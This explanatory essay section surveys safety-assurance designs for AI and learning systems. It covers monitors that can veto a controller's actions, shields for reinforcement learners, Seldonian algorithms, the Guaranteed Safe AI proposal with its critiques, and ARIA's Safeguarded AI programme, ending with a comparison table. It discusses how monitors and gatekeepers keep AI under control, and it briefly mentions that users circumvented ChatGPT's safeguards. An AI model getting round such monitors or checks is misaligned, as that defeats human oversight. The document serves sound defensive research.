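Researchers now propose the same arrangement for controllers built with large pretrained models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as separating capability from authority, since the advanced controller proposes actions but affects the machine only while a monitor permits it. This suits a machine that can stop, hover or return to base better than it suits a software agent, because some of a software agent's actions can't be undone. An operator can restore deleted files from a backup, but no controller can recall an email containing a customer's bank details after someone has read it. For such actions, the monitor has to check each one beforehand and be able to refuse it.

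### Shielding a learning agent

An agent that learns by trial and error is most dangerous while it is learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a program called a shield, which engineers compute in advance from a formal safety rule and a model of how the environment can respond. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, while one placed after the agent replaces only the actions that would break the rule.

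In one test problem, an agent learns to operate a water tank's valve with as little energy as possible, while the shield prevents the tank from overflowing or running dry. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres. With the valve open, 1 or 2 litres flow in every second, and users draw off 0 or 1. To protect the motor, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

Opening the valve at 97 litres could make the tank overflow, because the valve has to stay open for three seconds. The level can't rise above 99 in the first second, but it could reach 101 in the next. The engineers therefore have to work backwards from every possible overflow. In three seconds the level can rise by at most 6 litres, so the shield allows the agent to open the valve only at 94 litres or below. It allows the agent to close the valve only if the tank holds enough for three seconds of heavy use with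 no inflow.

The agent can then explore freely, because every action available to it is safe. If its learning method is eventually-optimal, and the shielded problem still meets that method's assumptions, the agent's choices will approach the best that the rule permits. The agent also follows the rule from the first step, which learning methods such as R-MAX and Inq do not guarantee on their own. The best permitted policy may be worse than the best policy overall. For example, if users nearly always draw water, the agent could safely fill the tank higher than the shield allows.

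When a shield placed after a learning agent replaces the agent's action, the designer should credit the reward to the action actually taken. Suppose the agent chooses "open" at 97 litres and the shield substitutes "stay closed". If the designer credits the reward that follows to "open", the agent will learn that opening the valve at 97 litres works well. It will then depend on the shield permanently, and may cause a flood if someone removes it.

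The shield protects only against dangers its designers have described. For example, the shield's calculations no longer hold if a burst pipe lets in 5 litres a second. The mentor-guided pessimistic agent also covers unforeseen dangers, but it needs a trustworthy mentor and is far from practical. A shield can be computed exactly for a tank with 101 levels and a few valve positions, but as the number of states rises, the computation grows as fast as in other exact methods.

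### Algorithms that may return no solution

A shield needs a model of what can happen next, but a designer often has only records of past cases. For this situation, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed Seldonian algorithms in a 2019 *Science* article, "Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines". The algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

The user of a Seldonian algorithm states what must not happen, as a function *g* that is above zero when a solution is unacceptable, and chooses a permitted probability of failure δ. If *a*(*D*) is the solution that algorithm *a* returns for data *D*, the algorithm must satisfy

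Pr( *g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm may also return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable. Without this option, no algorithm could meet the condition when there is too little data or when every available solution is unacceptable.

Suppose the garage wants a new program to decide which vans are safe to drive, and insists that it miss at most 5 per cent of brake-fluid leaks, with δ = 0.05. A simple Seldonian algorithm divides the garage's records into two parts. It uses the first part to find the most useful program that seems likely to meet the limit. It then runs that program once on the second part, where it counts the missed leaks and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality:

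upper limit = observed miss rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) )

*n* is the number of leaking vans in the second part. With 1,000 leaking vans, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. A program that misses 1 per cent of them has an upper limit of 4.9 per cent, so the algorithm returns it. With 200, the margin is 8.7 points, and the algorithm returns "no solution found" even for a program that misses none. By this formula, the garage needs at least 600 leaking vans before any program can pass, though sharper statistical tests need fewer.

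The algorithm can use the second part only once, because if it tested many programs, a bad one might pass by luck, as with the depot's parcel rules. The owner can also undo the guarantee by starting again with fresh records whenever the answer is "no solution found". If every candidate is unacceptable and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within 20 rounds is 64 per cent.

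In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of about 43,000 Brazilian students from their entrance exams, with a limit on how far the errors could favour men or women. Standard methods made predictions that favoured men. The Seldonian algorithms returned no solution when they had little data, but made predictions within the limit when they had more.

"No solution found" is a safe result only if the user has a safe fallback. The garage can keep having a mechanic inspect every van. But if its present method misses 20 per cent of leaks, rejecting a program whose true miss rate is 6 per cent leaves more leaking vans on the road than using it would. The guarantee covers only what the algorithm returns, not whether the existing practice is any better.

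### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this way of working to very capable AI systems. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally according to limits on risk that society has chosen.
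- A verifier produces a proof or other certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate may prove that the system never violates the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. In its weakest form, it is an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct only eventually, as computing time grows.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A car that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, they write, probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. For 95 per cent confidence,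 the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. The result may also stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

#### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics focus on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk of failure. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

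He thinks accurate models of living things are even further out of reach. Predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. For a chatbot, engineers would also have to model what readers do with its answers and define misinformation precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

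Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, also objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that checking a system against a world model still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that the world model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, a sound model of a warehouse might include only the assumption that nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, without predicting where each worker will walk. If the robot needs 1 second and 1 metre to stop, it can avoid ever hitting anyone while moving by starting to brake whenever a person is within 4 metres. However, it will hardly move in a busy aisle, and the guarantee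 fails if someone exceeds the assumed speed, for example on a bicycle.

The co-author applies the same idea to viruses. A program could check whether any protein in the virus can help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but the co-author accepts this. It would be much easier than Dickson's simulation, though still beyond present abilities. It also covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

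Hatfield-Dodds's point about parameters has a good answer, because the proposal lets a verifier check the AI system's outputs instead of its internal workings, as Lean's kernel does with proofs. His point about the world model is harder to answer. The co-author's main reply is to add a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a backup system when they disagree. With the black-box form of Simplex, the verifier then only needs to look a couple of steps ahead at a time.

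A safety guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring is meant to detect signs that it isn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who calls claims of useful sound models "risible", is therefore mistaken to argue that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But monitoring helps only if the signs appear while there is still time to act, so it would be little use against a slow poison.

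Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum copy, asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology when the proposal is meant for AI systems able to exploit it. The co-author had already conceded much of this in the post, which describes the approach as unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. That excludes many of the uses people now want AI agents for.

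#### What has been built since

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, which Dalrymple led at first, aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

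Both aims have since shrunk. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models. General models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that £18 million moved from that part to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

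ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress that had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A safer way of deploying AI reduces risk much less if anyone can obtain a similar system without those safeguards.

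The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good evidence that verified software resists attack. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the amount of work people had to do to write the proofs, which AI can now reduce.

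This choice avoids most of Dickson's objections, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the hardware that runs it, both of which engineers designed. It is also consistent with his main claim, since he never disputed that software can be verified. He also expected AI to help with proofs, but thought modelling and specification would be harder. Ammann similarly writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine carefully.

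### The designs compared

An operator choosing among these designs needs to know what each one guarantees and how they would find out if it failed. Some of the worst failures give no warning, such as when an exact planner uses an outdated map.

| Design | Promise | Assumption most likely to fail | How failure shows | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-optimal | The best choice by its own model, every time it acts | The model and objective are right | Poor results from a correct calculation | Small, fully described problems, such as delivery routes |
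| Eventually-optimal through computing | Choices reach or approach the best one with unlimited time | There is enough time | Often no sign, unless the method reports an error bound | Long-term planning for a problem that stays the same |
| Eventually-optimal through experience | Choices approach the best available with unlimited experience | Mistakes are recoverable | An accident while exploring, or years of poor results | Simulations and games |
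| Most-probably-correct, with a proven bound | Error below a stated limit, with a stated probability | New cases resemble the old ones | The error rate rises when conditions change | Sorting and screening in large numbers |
| Most-probably-correct, without a bound (including language-model agents) | None, only a measured success rate | Real work resembles the tests | Plausible wrong answers | Drafts and proposals that someone else checks |
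| Proposer with an exact checker | Every accepted answer meets the formal statement | The statement expresses what the user wants | A valid proof of the wrong thing, or no answer | Mathematics and critical software |
| Proposer with an imperfect checker | Most accepted answers are right, if enough proposals are | The checker's error rate stays the same | Errors pile up on the hardest questions | Code with thorough tests, where mistakes are cheap to fix |
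| Runtime assurance | The machine stays within a safe region | Sensors and brakes work as modelled | The backup takes over too late, or too often | Aircraft, vehicles and robots |
| Shielded learner | The agent keeps a stated rule, even while learning | The model includes everything the environment can do | The rule is broken after an event the model excluded | Learning to control small, well-understood equipment |
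| Seldonian algorithm | An unacceptable solution is returned with probability at most δ | Future cases resemble the records | Frequent "no solution found", or harm after conditions change | Decisions based on records, with a safe fallback |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The system meets its specification, according to the world model | The world model covers every relevant effect | Observations disagree with the model, perhaps too late | Verified software now, perhaps power grids and supply chains later |
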